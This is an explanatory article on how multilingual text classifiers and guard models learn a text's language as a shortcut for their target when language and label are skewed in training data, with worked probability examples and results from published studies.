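# How multilingual text classifiers learn language instead of their target, and how to prevent it

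## What does it mean for a text classifier to become a language detector?

A text classifier is a program that assigns a piece of writing to a category, such as spam or legitimate mail, toxic or acceptable comment, sports news or market news. Many classifiers now work in dozens of languages. Such a classifier can learn to recognise the language of a text and use it as a proxy for the property it was supposed to find, an error that a single-language classifier cannot make. *HaloGuard 1.0* (2026), a technical report on a guard model (a classifier that checks the prompts or answers of a language model for harmful content), describes an early design that scored the Chinese for "the weather is nice today" as unsafe, with a confidence close to 1. The developers had translated only their harmful examples, so non-Latin script was associated with harm in the training data.

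### From labelled examples to a score

To build a classifier, people, or increasingly language models, first label each text in a collection as positive if it has the property the developers want to detect, called the target, and negative if it doesn't. A training program then runs the texts through the model in small batches, compares the outputs with the labels, and adjusts the model's internal numbers a little each time to reduce the difference. The labels don't explain why a text is positive, so the model can learn to use any feature of the text that helps predict the label.

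Developers usually start with a multilingual encoder, a neural network that turns a text in any of many languages into a list of numbers, called its representation. The encoder has already learned much about those languages by filling in hidden words in very large collections of text. Developers add a small classification layer on top and train the whole network on their labelled examples, which is called fine-tuning. *mmBERT* (Marone, Weller and colleagues, 2025) traces these encoders from mBERT, which covers 104 languages, and XLM-R, which covers 100, to its own model, which covers more than 1,800. Encoders cannot write text and get less attention than the models behind chatbots, but they are small and fast, and they classify better than text-generating models of the same size. A guard model can also be a text-generating model, such as HaloGuard 1.0, which writes out its verdict.

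These representations retain information about the language of the text. *Deep Learning Models for Multilingual Hate Speech Detection* (Aluru, Mathew and colleagues, 2020) points out that mBERT encodes language identity even though it was trained without language tags. *Understanding the effects of language-specific class imbalance in multilingual fine-tuning* (Jung and van der Plas, 2024) describes such representations as partly shared across languages and partly specific to each. A classification layer can therefore use the language of a text, whether or not anyone wants it to.

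A text classifier normally outputs a score between 0 and 1. To turn the score into a decision, someone has to choose a threshold above which a text counts as positive. Google's teaching page *Thresholds and the confusion matrix* uses spam as its example. Emails scoring 0.51 and 0.99 both go to the spam folder at a threshold of 0.5, but only the second does at 0.95. A legitimate email in the spam folder is a false positive, and spam in the inbox is a false negative. The false positive rate is the share of truly negative texts that the classifier flags. Raising the threshold lowers this rate but increases the number of false negatives.

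AUC ("area under the curve") does not depend on a threshold. Google's *Classification* defines it as the probability that a randomly chosen positive example scores higher than a randomly chosen negative one. A perfect ranking has an AUC of 1.0, and random guessing has an AUC of 0.5.

### Balanced totals, skewed combinations

Suppose a company collects 1,000 prompts to train a guard model. Half are in English and half in Hindi; half are harmful and half harmless. On either count the collection looks balanced. The combination may still look like this:

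| | Harmful | Harmless | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| English | 100 | 400 | 500 |
| Hindi | 400 | 100 | 500 |
| Total | 500 | 500 | 1,000 |

Each of the four inner boxes is a language-label cell, which contains all examples with one language and one label. Harmful prompts make up 80% of the Hindi prompts and 20% of the English prompts. This difference between languages in the share of positive examples is called language-label skew. The totals in the margins don't show it, so a developer who only counts languages and labels separately will miss it.

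Jung and van der Plas deliberately built datasets of this kind, including one from Amazon product reviews in six languages. The six languages were equally common in it, and so were the ratings from one to five stars. But 6.6% of the French, Spanish and Japanese reviews had one star and 33.3% had five, while 33.3% of the German, English and Chinese reviews had one star and 6.6% had five.

*UNMASK* (2026), a paper on finding shortcuts in text classifiers, puts the condition in general form. Write Y for the label and A for some attribute of the text. The training data contain a correlation between label y and attribute value a whenever

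P(Y = y | A = a) ≠ P(Y = y).

In the table, the probability that a prompt is harmful is 0.5, and the probability that it is harmful given that it is in Hindi is 0.8. The formula describes only the dataset. *UNMASK* adds that a trained model may exploit only some of the correlated attributes, so skew makes the failure possible but doesn't prove that it has happened. The formula also doesn't distinguish an accident of data collection from a real regularity in the world. For example, Spanish texts mention Spanish cities more often than German texts do (*Beyond the Rosetta Stone*, 2025), which isn't a flaw in the data.

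A model that exploits such a correlation has learned a shortcut. *Shortcut Learning in Deep Neural Networks* (Geirhos, Jacobsen and colleagues, 2020) defines a shortcut as a decision rule that performs well on standard benchmarks but fails to transfer to harder conditions, such as real use. "Hindi, therefore harmful" is one such rule. It gives the right answer for 800 of the 1,000 prompts above, but would misclassify nearly all ordinary traffic from Hindi speakers, because nearly all of it is harmless.

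In statistics, a confound is a hidden factor tied to two things at once, so that one of them appears to explain the other. A classifier with a language confound seems to detect harm when it is partly detecting Hindi. The term is slightly loose here, because language can become a shortcut in several ways. *Disentangling Spurious Correlations* (Grunenwald, Crabbé and colleagues, 2026) distinguishes confounding from selection bias and from features that the label itself generates, and any of these mechanisms can be responsible. If the forum a text comes from determines both its language and how nasty the posts are, that is confounding in the strict sense. If collectors search for slurs in one language and sample at random in another, that is selection bias. If a developer translates only the harmful prompts, the label determines the language. "Language confound" is a convenient name for the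 result in all these cases because the model sees the same imbalance between language and label, but a developer would have to change something different in each.

### Where the skew comes from

Outside experiments, skew in a dataset is almost always unintended. Labelled text in several languages is scarce, so researchers pool corpora that separate teams built, each in its own language and under its own rules. Dang, Mitrović and Granitzer (2026) pooled sixteen hate speech corpora for *Toward Generalized Cross-Lingual Hateful Language Detection with Web-Scale Data* and mapped every label to either "hate" or "neutral". In the pooled training data, 49% of the English texts were labelled "hate", against 36% of the German, 22% of the Spanish and 17% of the Vietnamese.

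One labelling decision accounts for the gap between English and German. The pool includes a corpus of English tweets, by Davidson and colleagues, that labels hateful and merely offensive tweets separately. Dang and colleagues counted both as hate, which makes the corpus 83% positive. Aluru and colleagues, who had earlier merged sixteen sources in nine languages, dropped the offensive tweets, which left the same corpus about 26% positive. Without this corpus, the positive share of English texts in the 2026 pool falls to about 34%, just under the German share. Dang and colleagues acknowledge that merging hate, offence and abuse into one class is a simplification. They worry about its effect on comparisons between datasets, but it also changes how well a text's language predicts its label.

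The shares also depend on how each team collected its texts. Hate is rare in ordinary writing. When Dang and colleagues had language models label pages from web forums and similar sites, the models labeled over 97% of them neutral. To get enough positive examples, teams have to search for them, often by keyword, which raises the share of hate by different amounts in different datasets. *Multilingual Hate Speech Detection and Counterspeech Generation* (2026), a survey, warns that keyword sampling can lead to false positives, particularly in Arabic datasets, and lists inconsistent annotation across merged datasets as a separate complication.

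A classifier can learn a difference between languages that is the reverse of the real one. In the data pooled by Aluru and colleagues, about 11% of the German texts and 42% of the Indonesian texts are hateful. *HateDay* (2024), a study of a representative sample from one day on Twitter, found hate in 1.0% of German tweets and 0.3% of Indonesian ones. Hate is therefore almost four times as common in Indonesian as in German in the pooled training data, but it was less than a third as common on Twitter.

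Translation can skew a dataset much faster. Translating only the harmful class, as the early HaloGuard design did, leaves each new language with few or no harmless examples. Translating both classes is far better, but filters can then remove one class more often in some languages. Translation models also sometimes refuse to translate harmful text. *HaloGuard 1.0* puts this loss at typically 5% to 20% of the harmful examples per language, and higher in low-resource languages. If a language starts with equal numbers of harmful and harmless examples, losing 20% of the harmful ones leaves it 44% harmful, which is a mild skew.

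Quality checks can skew the data even more. The HaloGuard developers used a second model to check that translated harmful prompts had kept their intent, but they did not check harmless translations this way. In a trial on Amharic, the model rejected 29 of 30 translations that manual review found accurate. The developers turned the check off for Amharic and some other African languages. Had they left it on, it would have removed nearly all the harmful Amharic examples and made Amharic a sign of safety, the reverse of the skew in the Chinese case.

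A dataset can also be skewed because it accurately records real differences in base rate, the share of texts in a language that are truly positive. The *HateDay* figures suggest such differences, though the levels are uncertain. *HateDay* reports an average of 0.7% across languages and countries, while *The Enforcement and Feasibility of Hate Speech Moderation* (Tonneau, Thurgood and colleagues, 2026) estimates 0.29% across eight languages.

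### The Reuters corpus and its balanced replacement

News archives show that skew needs neither careless labelling nor translation. The Reuters Corpus Volume 2 holds 487,000 news stories in thirteen languages. Local reporters wrote them, so the stories in one language are not translations of those in another. For years it was the standard material for testing whether a topic classifier trained in one language would work in a second. Schwenk and Li (2018), in *A Corpus for Multilingual Document Classification in Eight Languages*, counted the stories that fall under exactly one of the four top-level topics and found very different mixes. These are five of the nine languages they list:

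| Language | Corporate | Economics | Government and social | Markets |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| English | 39.8% | 6.2% | 29.5% | 24.5% |
| French | 21.6% | 6.3% | 60.2% | 11.8% |
| Spanish | 15.0% | 8.6% | 9.0% | 67.3% |
| Chinese | 18.2% | 19.7% | 2.8% | 59.4% |
| Danish | 56.6% | 7.5% | 5.3% | 30.6% |

Earlier researchers reported accuracies above 90% for transfer between English and German, below 80% for English and French, and below 70% for English and Spanish. Schwenk and Li saw experimental evidence that these gaps were likely caused by differences in class shares between the test sets, rather than by French and Spanish being harder to transfer to from English. Corporate news made up at most 2% of the English and German test stories, but 21% of the French and 15% of the Spanish.

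A model trained only on English cannot learn a language shortcut, because the language never varies. When the training data pools several languages, the differences in their topic shares become a clue to the topic. With equal numbers of stories from each of the nine languages, answering "markets" every time would be right for about 36% of stories. Knowing only each story's language and answering with that language's most common topic would be right for about 48%.

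The replacement, which Schwenk and Li named MLDoc, takes the same number of stories for each topic in each of eight languages, with 4,000 test stories per language and up to 10,000 for training. Knowing the language then gives no information about the topic. Schwenk and Li anticipate the objection that real problems typically have uneven class shares, and answer that a benchmark with uneven shares measures tricks for handling imbalance instead of transfer between languages. That seems right for a benchmark, but it does not settle what to do with a classifier that will be used on real French news, where government stories do predominate.

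### Two neighbouring problems

A classifier can also do badly in a language because it was trained on too little text in that language. In preliminary tests for HaloGuard 1.0, an English-trained guard missed translated harmful prompts far more often than the English originals. *A Survey of Toxicity Detection and Mitigation Strategies for Multilingual Language Models* (Dan, Beniwal and Hartvigsen, 2026) also describes performance as uneven across scripts, dialects and languages with little text for pretraining.

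Weak understanding of a language and a language confound can have different symptoms. With weak understanding, harmful and harmless texts in the language get similar scores or scores in no particular order. A language confound raises or lowers the scores of a whole language but may preserve the order within it, so a harmful Chinese prompt may still score higher than the remark about the weather. *HaloGuard 1.0* attributes both failures to an unbalanced mix of languages, which is reasonable for that system, but fixing one can worsen the other. The obvious way to catch more harm in Chinese is to add harmful Chinese examples, but adding only those caused the error on the weather remark.

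Communities also differ in what counts as the target. Dan and colleagues note that an expression may be harmless, reclaimed or simply dialectal in one community and offensive in another, and *HateDay* found forms of hate specific to one setting, such as casteism in India. So a classifier may be right to score a phrase higher than its literal translation in another language. Speakers of the language are best placed to judge whether it is. Chinese speakers, for example, would almost certainly reject an unsafe label on a remark about nice weather. If speakers disagree about a reclaimed slur, the label itself is in dispute, and rebalancing the languages won't resolve it.

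## Why does a skewed training set reward reading the language?

Suppose the company with the English and Hindi prompts collects a larger set with a stronger skew. It now has 10,000 prompts, half in each language and half of them harmful, but 90% of the Hindi prompts are harmful against 10% of the English ones:

| | Harmful | Harmless | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| English | 500 | 4,500 | 5,000 |
| Hindi | 4,500 | 500 | 5,000 |
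| Total | 5,000 | 5,000 | 10,000 |

A rule that ignores the content and flags everything in Hindi gets 9,000 of the 10,000 prompts right, which is 90% accuracy. Even a perfect learner with unlimited data would use the language here, so a result like this doesn't require a weak model or careless training. Bayes' rule shows why, and how much the language would affect the prediction.

### The score as a sum of two terms

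Write x for the text, l for its language, and Y for the label, which is 1 for harmful and 0 for harmless. (The text already reveals its language, but it helps to write l separately.) By Bayes' rule, the probability that the text is harmful is

P(Y=1 | x, l) = P(x | Y=1, l) × P(Y=1 | l) / P(x | l).

The same formula holds for Y=0. Dividing the first by the second cancels P(x | l) and leaves the odds that the text is harmful. Taking logarithms then turns the product into a sum:

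ln [P(Y=1 | x, l) / P(Y=0 | x, l)] = ln [P(x | Y=1, l) / P(x | Y=0, l)] + ln [P(Y=1 | l) / P(Y=0 | l)].

The left side is the log-odds of harm, which is 0 at a probability of 50% and positive above it. The first term on the right, the content term, is a log-likelihood ratio. It compares how likely the text is among the harmful prompts in its language with how likely it is among the harmless ones. The second term is the log-odds of the base rate in that language, a fixed offset that is the same for every text in the language. In the running example, the offset is ln(0.9/0.1) = 2.197 for Hindi and ln(0.1/0.9) = −2.197 for English.

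Two prompts with equally suspicious content therefore differ by 4.394 in log-odds if one is in Hindi and the other in English, which is a factor of 81 in the odds. *Local data augmentation for imbalanced binary classification* (2026) proves that changing the share of positive examples in the training data adds a constant to the log-odds and preserves the order of the texts. When the share differs by language, each language gets its own constant, so texts keep their order within Hindi and within English but not across the two languages.

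*Change is Hard* (Yang, Zhang and colleagues, 2023) splits the probability of a label into three factors: one for the content, one for attributes such as the background of an image, and one for the overall frequency of the label. In the running example, the attribute is language, and the frequency factor is 0.5 for both labels, so the whole skew is in the attribute factor. If language is equally informative whatever the content, this factor is nine times as large for "harmful" as for "harmless" when the text is in Hindi. The natural log of nine is 2.197, which is the same offset as before.

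*Fairness Under Group-Conditional Prior Probability Shift* (2026) uses the same identity for groups in general. It considers a classifier used in a setting where the groups' base rates have changed, but the positive and negative examples in each group look the same as before. The content term is then still correct and only the offset is wrong. This would happen if a guard model trained on these 10,000 prompts were used on prompts from ordinary Hindi speakers. An offset of 2.197 would be right if 90% of their prompts were harmful.

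Offsets in real datasets are often smaller. In the hate speech corpora that Dang and colleagues pooled, 49% of the English texts and 17% of the Vietnamese texts are labeled "hate", which gives offsets of −0.04 and −1.59. A Vietnamese text therefore needs content evidence almost five times as strong as an English text does to reach the same score.

### How training arrives at the offset

Most classifiers learn by minimising the log-loss, also called cross-entropy. For each example this is minus the logarithm of the probability that the model gave to the correct label. Suppose a model reads only the language and gives every Hindi prompt the same probability p of being harmful. Its average loss on the Hindi prompts is

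−0.9 ln p − 0.1 ln(1 − p).

The loss is 0.693 at p = 0.5 and reaches its minimum of 0.325 at p = 0.9. Learning one fact about each language therefore cuts the model's loss by more than half.

The slope of the log-loss with respect to a model's log-odds is the output probability minus the label. If every output starts at 0.5, the average slope over the Hindi prompts is 0.5 − 0.9 = −0.4, so each training step raises the Hindi scores. The average slope over the English prompts is 0.5 − 0.1 = +0.4, so each step lowers the English scores. This continues until the outputs reach 0.9 for Hindi and 0.1 for English, which are log-odds of 2.197 and −2.197.

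Information theory measures the same reward in bits. Since half of all prompts are harmful, the label has 1 bit of uncertainty. Knowing the language reduces this to −0.9 log₂ 0.9 − 0.1 log₂ 0.1 ≈ 0.47 bits, so language carries 0.53 bits of information about the label.

The same reasoning applies when language is not the only input. As Puli, Zhang and colleagues (2023) point out in *Don't blame Dataset Shift! Shortcut Learning due to Gradients and Cross Entropy*, the goal of training on the log-loss is the Bayes-optimal predictor of the training data, which combines everything informative in the input. Liu, Zhang and colleagues (2022) derive the same offset differently in *Avoiding spurious correlations via logit correction*. They compare an ordinarily trained classifier with one that maximises the average accuracy over all combinations of label and attribute. The ordinary classifier's scores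 equal the other classifier's scores plus the logarithm of each combination's share of the data. In the running example, harmful Hindi prompts make up 45% of the data and harmless Hindi prompts 5%, so the offset is again ln 0.45 − ln 0.05 ≈ 2.197.

### An optimal classifier that flags nearly all harmless Hindi

Suppose the classifier also sees a weak sign of harm in the content, equally strong in both languages. The content term s is a log-likelihood ratio that follows a normal distribution with variance 1 and a mean of +0.5 for harmful prompts and −0.5 for harmless ones. *The distribution of calibrated likelihood-ratios in speaker recognition* (2013) shows that if a log-likelihood ratio is normal for one class, it must also be normal for the other, with the same variance and the opposite mean. The variance must also be twice the size of the mean, so a single number sets the strength of the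 signal.

A classifier that ignores the language does best by flagging a prompt when s is above 0. This rule is right for 69.1% of prompts, which is Φ(0.5), where Φ(z) is the share of a standard normal distribution below z. The content signal s carries about 0.16 bits, less than a third of what the language carries.

With the language, the optimal rule is to flag a prompt when s plus the offset is above 0. A Hindi prompt then only needs an s above −2.197, while an English prompt needs an s above 2.197. The share that the classifier flags in each language-label cell follows from the distance between the threshold and the mean:

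| Cell | Mean of s | Threshold for s | Share flagged |
|---|---|---|---|
| Harmful Hindi | 0.5 | −2.197 | Φ(2.697) = 99.65% |
| Harmless Hindi | −0.5 | −2.197 | Φ(1.697) = 95.5% |
| Harmful English | 0.5 | 2.197 | Φ(−1.697) = 4.5% |
| Harmless English | −0.5 | 2.197 | Φ(−2.697) = 0.35% |

The classifier correctly labels 99.65% of harmful Hindi prompts and 4.5% of harmless ones, so on new data with the same skew, its accuracy in Hindi is 0.9 × 99.65% + 0.1 × 4.5% = 90.1%. In English, both the skew and the two accuracy rates are reversed, so the overall accuracy is also 90.1%. On balanced data, where half the prompts in each language are harmful, accuracy drops to 0.5 × 99.65% + 0.5 × 4.5% = 52.1%.

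That is barely better than chance, and 17 points worse than using the content alone. But a developer who tests both classifiers on held-out prompts from the same collection will see 90.1% accuracy for the one that uses language and 69.1% for the one that uses only content, and will choose the wrong one. Using content as well adds only 0.1 points to the 90% from the rule "Hindi means harmful". About 95% of prompts have an s between −2.197 and 2.197, and the classifier flags all of those in Hindi and passes all of those in English.

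The classifier's false positive rate is 95.5% for Hindi and 0.35% for English. Its false negatives are just as lopsided toward English, where it misses 95.5% of harmful prompts. Complaints from Hindi speakers might reveal the false positives, but someone who gets a harmful English prompt past the guard has little reason to report it.

### Why language is an easy cue to learn

The discussion so far has assumed an ideal learner, but real networks can rely on an easy cue more than its statistical value justifies. In *On the Foundations of Shortcut Learning*, Hermann, Mobahi and colleagues (2023) distinguish a feature's predictivity (how reliably it indicates the label) from its availability (how easily a model can extract it). They built artificial datasets with two features and amplified one, by making it larger or repeating it across the input, to make it more available. With enough amplification,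 networks relied more on that feature even when the other predicted the label better. This bias grew with network depth, and linear models were relatively free of it.

An image experiment in the same work is closer to the language case. Each image held a circle and a square, and the colour of each shape was a clue to the label. The classifier relied too much on the circle's colour when the circle covered more of the image, even when that colour was the less reliable clue.

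Nearly every token (a word or piece of a word) in a Hindi prompt marks it as Hindi, often by its script alone, while a single phrase may be all that makes the prompt harmful. Language can also be identified early in a model's processing. In *Where Are Language-Specific Features Represented in Multilingual LLMs?*, Martins and Dunn (2026) trained a simple linear classifier that could tell some 200 languages apart from the first layer of a small Llama model.

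Harm usually takes more computation to detect, because it depends on how words combine. "How do I kill" is alarming when followed by "my neighbour" but routine when followed by "a frozen process", so neither half is enough to determine the label. LaBonte and Muthukumar (2026), in *SGD Provably Prioritizes a Shortcut Spurious Feature in the XOR Model*, analyse about the simplest task of this kind. The correct label depends on whether two inputs differ, so the network needs both to work it out. A third input, the shortcut, agrees with the label in most examples. They prove that a small network trained in the usual way learns the shortcut first, and exponentially fast. Once the network fits most examples with a large margin, learning slows down and the real rule stays suppressed. The network ends up almost always right when the shortcut agrees with the label and almost always wrong when it doesn't,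 even with enough data to learn the real rule if the shortcut were absent.

The proof only covers extreme skew, where the share of exceptions to the shortcut approaches zero as the number of inputs grows. But LaBonte and Muthukumar saw the same suppression in a simulation with 10% exceptions, the same share as in the running example. They have preliminary evidence that with a fixed share of exceptions, the network eventually learns the real rule too but keeps the shortcut.

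This suppression happens because once a classifier fits most examples through a shortcut, the loss on them flattens out and leaves little signal for learning anything else. *Generative Classifiers Avoid Shortcut Solutions* (Li, Kumar and Pathak, 2025) gives this explanation and reports that, on a dataset of online comments, the training signal from the majority examples quickly vanished. In the running example, suppose the classifier multiplies s by a weight that starts at zero and adds the result to its language score. While all outputs are still 0.5, the average push on that weight is 0.25. Once the outputs reach 0.9 for Hindi and 0.1 for English, the push is only 0.09. Content is as informative about each prompt as before, but using it can now reduce the loss much less.

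Most of these experiments trained networks from scratch. Pretrained encoders can also learn such shortcuts, although pretraining should make the content easier to use. In *Navigating the Shortcut Maze*, Zhou, Tang and colleagues (2024) fine-tuned BERT, an English encoder from 2018, on short texts. They inserted the word "honestly" into every text labelled "excitement", none labelled "neutral", and some of those labelled with two other emotions. The model classified 91.4% of test texts correctly when they had the same pattern and 20.3% when the pattern was reversed. Larger Llama models were not reliably more robust. Language is a cue in nearly every token, so it should be at least as easy to pick up as one inserted word. Jung and van der Plas found that even words with no bearing on a review's rating shifted mBERT's predictions towards the ratings that were common in the words' language.

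The architecture may contribute too. *Sometimes less is more* (Paren, 2026) compared transformers, the networks behind nearly all current language models, with plain feed-forward networks on artificial puzzles. The transformers handled noise better, but they struggled to learn complex features that predicted the label well, even with a lot of data. The comparison is rough because the transformers had about 35 times as many parameters and different training settings.

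### More data and stronger content

Collecting more prompts from the same sources doesn't remove the offset, because the offset depends on the proportions of harmful and harmless prompts. With 5,000 Hindi prompts, of which 4,500 are harmful, the estimate of 2.197 has a standard error of about 0.05. With a hundred times as many prompts in the same proportions, the standard error falls to about 0.005, but the estimate stays at 2.197.

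More data can still help if it improves the content term. In *A Compression Perspective on Simplicity Bias*, Marty, Elmoznino and colleagues (2026) offer a theory of when this happens, which treats learning as compression. A complicated rule takes longer to describe than a simple one, but it only has to be described once, while the benefit of better predictions grows with every example. They tested the theory by training networks to tell small handwritten digits from large ones in images where the digit's colour was an easy but imperfect clue. With little data the networks relied on colour, and with more data they switched to the digit's shape, which predicted the label better.

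In another version of the task, each image carried a watermark that revealed its source, and the sources differed in how well other clues worked. The watermark predicted the label better than the shape did, but it was hard to learn. As the amount of data grew, the networks first relied more on the shape, then shifted to the watermark. A text's language also reveals its source, but it is far easier to learn than arbitrary watermarks. So there is probably no amount of data that is enough for a network to learn the content but too little for it to detect the language.

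A stronger content signal does shrink the effect. *The distribution of calibrated likelihood functions on the probability-likelihood Aitchison simplex* (2025) notes that the two classes become easier to separate as the mean of the log-likelihood ratio grows, even though the variance grows with it. Keeping the offsets at 2.197 and −2.197 and raising the mean gives these results for the optimal classifier:

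| Mean and variance of s | Content alone | With language, skewed data | With language, balanced data | Harmless Hindi flagged |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ±0.5 and 1 | 69.1% | 90.1% | 52.1% | 95.5% |
| ±2 and 4 | 84.1% | 93.0% | 72.1% | 53.9% |
| ±4.5 and 9 | 93.3% | 96.6% | 88.3% | 22.1% |
| ±8 and 16 | 97.7% | 98.8% | 96.1% | 7.3% |

The three middle columns give accuracy. The offset is the same size in every row, but further down the table, fewer texts are close enough to the borderline for it to change the outcome. Even in the last row, where content alone would give the right answer 97.7% of the time, the classifier flags 7.3% of the harmless Hindi prompts and only 0.5% of the harmless English ones. The table is based on equally strong content signals in both languages. If a model handles Hindi less well than English, its content term for Hindi is weaker and the offset determines the outcome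 in more Hindi cases, so the damage is worst in the languages the model handles least well.

A trained network can also do worse than the table suggests. If the content determined the label perfectly, the optimal classifier would ignore the language. Puli and colleagues tested whether ordinary training finds that solution. They gave a linear model one feature that always matched the label, a shortcut that matched it 90% of the time but was ten times as large, and 298 features of pure noise. After training on 1,000 examples, the model classified all of them correctly, but its accuracy was below 40% on test data where the shortcut was wrong 90% of the time. It had used the shortcut for most of the training examples and fitted the exceptions using the noise features, in effect memorising them.

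Puli and colleagues prove that, in this linear setting, training on the log-loss favours such solutions, because a large feature lets the model separate the classes with smaller weights. It would take an experiment to show whether a fine-tuned encoder treats language the same way, but it could quite plausibly memorise the 1,000 prompts in the running example that break the rule "Hindi means harmful".

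## How much does the skew change a trained model?

To isolate the effect of language-label skew, researchers have to train the same model on two datasets that differ only in that skew. Jung and van der Plas published such a comparison in March 2024. Earlier work had mostly looked at multilingual encoders fine-tuned on a single language, where a language shortcut can't arise.

### One model, two training sets

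The study covers two tasks. In the first, the model predicts the star rating of an Amazon review in any of six languages. The other task, XNLI, tests inference in French and English. The model reads two sentences and decides whether the second follows from the first (entailment), contradicts it, or does neither (neutral).

For each task, Jung and van der Plas drew two training sets of the same size (about 719,000 reviews or 524,000 sentence pairs), with as many texts in common as possible. In the balanced set, every label was equally common in every language. In the skewed set of reviews, described in the first section, ratings were mostly high in French, Spanish and Japanese and mostly low in German, English and Chinese. In the skewed XNLI set, half of the French sentence pairs were entailments and a sixth were contradictions, while English had the reverse.

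This skew is moderate. A rule that uses only the language would be right for 50% of the skewed sentence pairs, compared with 33% for random guessing, and for 33% of the reviews, compared with 20%. In the Hindi and English example, the same kind of rule was right 90% of the time.

They then fine-tuned mBERT on each set and tested it on balanced sets of 30,000 reviews and 6,600 sentence pairs. They used validation data with the same skew as the training data to choose which version of the model to keep, as a developer who hadn't noticed the skew would. They repeat the experiments with XLM-R in an appendix.

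### Slightly lower accuracy, very different predictions

| Model and task | Accuracy after balanced training | Accuracy after skewed training | Language probe after balanced training | Language probe after skewed training |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| mBERT, XNLI | 0.810 | 0.783 | 0.615 | 0.928 |
| mBERT, reviews | 0.580 | 0.556 | 0.613 | 0.847 |
| XLM-R, XNLI | 0.829 | 0.812 | 0.556 | 0.838 |
| XLM-R, reviews | 0.596 | 0.586 | 0.309 | 0.381 |

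Accuracy fell by 1.0 to 2.7 percentage points. Given the size of the test sets, these losses are between 2.5 and 6 standard errors, so they probably don't come from the choice of test texts. But Jung and van der Plas report only one result per setting, and retraining the same model from a different random start can also change accuracy a little. The effect is more credible because accuracy fell in all four comparisons, and per-language class weights recovered part of the loss each time.

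The predictions changed much more. These are the ratings that mBERT gave to the balanced test reviews after skewed training, where the correct figure in every box is 20%:

| Language of the review | 1 star | 2 stars | 3 stars | 4 stars | 5 stars |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| French, Spanish, Japanese | 13.9% | 20.6% | 20.1% | 19.6% | 25.8% |
| German, English, Chinese | 27.3% | 20.7% | 16.9% | 20.4% | 14.7% |

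The average predicted rating is about 3.2 stars in the first row and 2.7 in the second, although the true average is 3.0 in both. A shop that used this model to rate its products would score the same mix of opinions almost half a star lower if the customers wrote in German, English or Chinese. The two averages were 3.67 and 2.33 in the training data, so the model reproduced a little over a third of the difference.

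On XNLI, the model labelled 32.8% of the French pairs as entailments, but only 23.1% of the English ones. It labelled 28.1% of the French pairs and 41.1% of the English ones as contradictions. The true share is a third in every case. The French entailment figure is almost exactly right because the model generally predicted entailment too rarely, and the skew happened to cancel this out in French. Checking that figure alone would miss the error, which only shows when the languages are compared.

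The study doesn't break down the balanced model's predictions by language, so some of the gap might have another cause, such as German customers using harsher words for the same rating. But the predictions lean in the direction of the skew in both tasks, so the skew is probably the main cause.

### What the language probe measures

The last two columns of the first table come from a language probe, a simple classifier trained to predict a text's language from a model's internal representation of it. The probe here was a logistic regression on the single vector that the encoder produces to summarize a text. Guessing would be right 50% of the time for the two XNLI languages and 17% of the time for the six review languages.

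The probe identified the language only somewhat better than guessing after balanced training on XNLI, but almost always after skewed training. The effect also appeared on Wikipedia articles, which were not used in fine-tuning. On these articles, mBERT's probe score rose from 0.614 after balanced training to 0.899 after skewed training when the model was fine-tuned on XNLI, and from 0.480 to 0.646 when it was fine-tuned on the reviews.

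mBERT already encodes language after pretraining, so skewed training may have preserved this information rather than added it. Earlier work that Jung and van der Plas cite found that fine-tuning on one language makes mBERT's representations less language-specific. Perhaps balanced training discards information about language because it doesn't help with the task, while skewed training preserves it because it does. A probe score for mBERT before fine-tuning would help to settle this, but the study doesn't include one.

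XLM-R's score rose only from 0.309 to 0.381 on the reviews, compared with 0.389 to 0.744 on Wikipedia. This may be because the skew split the six languages into two groups, with identical ratings within each group, so the model gains from telling French from German but not from Spanish. If its representation contained only the group, the probe would name the right language a third of the time. Probing for the group itself would have been a more direct test.

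### Why accuracy falls so little

An offset corrects some of the borderline decisions it changes. If a model gives four and five stars nearly equal scores for a French review, the skew can make it predict five, which is sometimes right. On a balanced test, the corrections and new errors largely cancel out.

The two-class model from the previous section shows how large this effect can be. Suppose a classifier that uses only the content is right 81% of the time, about the same as mBERT on XNLI. Add an offset in favour of "positive" in language A and an equal one against it in language B, and test on balanced data:

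| Size of the offset | Accuracy | Share labelled positive in A | Share labelled positive in B |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 81.0% | 50.0% | 50.0% |
| 0.55 | 79.9% | 58.5% | 41.5% |
| 1.10 | 76.7% | 66.7% | 33.3% |

An offset of 1.10 is the natural logarithm of 3, the ratio of the common label to the rare one in the skewed XNLI data. Halving the offset halves the gap between the languages, from 33 points to 17, but cuts the accuracy loss to about a quarter, from 4.3 points to 1.1. For small offsets, the gap grows in proportion to the offset and the loss grows with its square. The comparison with mBERT is rough because XNLI has three labels, but it suggests that a model whose answers depend noticeably on the language should lose about two or three points of accuracy.

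### Which words count as evidence

The predictions show that the model treats languages differently. Jung and van der Plas used SHAP, a method Scott Lundberg and Su-In Lee introduced in 2017, to find which parts of a text cause this. SHAP divides a model's output among the input tokens.

Take a made-up review of two words, "livre excellent" (French for "excellent book"), to which a model gives a 0.70 probability of five stars. The method replaces words with a neutral mask and records how the probability changes. Suppose it is 0.20 with both words masked, which is called the base value, 0.26 with only "livre" visible, and 0.60 with only "excellent" visible. "Livre" then adds 0.06 if the method uncovers it first, and 0.10 if it uncovers "excellent" first. The SHAP value of "livre" is the average of the two, 0.08. For "excellent" the two steps are 0.44 and 0.40, so its value is 0.42. Together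 with the base value, they add up to the model's output:

0.20 + 0.08 + 0.42 = 0.70.

A longer text has too many possible orders to try them all, so the software estimates the averages from a limited number of maskings. In this example, "livre" should have a value near zero, because books can be good or bad. If the word still pushes the model towards five stars, the model may be responding to the fact that it is French.

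The researchers looked for this pattern by comparing the balanced and skewed models token by token. They counted a token as evidence for a label if its SHAP value in the balanced model was above 0.01, as evidence against the label if it was below −0.01, and as neutral otherwise. About 60% of tokens were neutral. For each test text, they added up how far the SHAP values in each group differed between the two models, then averaged these totals by language.

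In the skewed models, neutral German, English and Chinese tokens now raised the probability of one star, though they had no bearing on the rating. On XNLI, neutral tokens raised the probability of a label in the language where it was common and lowered it in the other language. Informative tokens lost some of their influence, especially in languages where the label was rare. Results were similar with a cutoff of 0.05 instead of 0.01.

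The informative tokens' loss of influence is weaker evidence than it seems, because the study selected them for their large values in the balanced model, and values selected for being extreme tend to be less extreme when measured again. A second model trained on the same balanced data would probably have shown some decline too. The result for neutral tokens is more convincing, because chance alone wouldn't shift them in opposite directions depending on how common the label was in their language.

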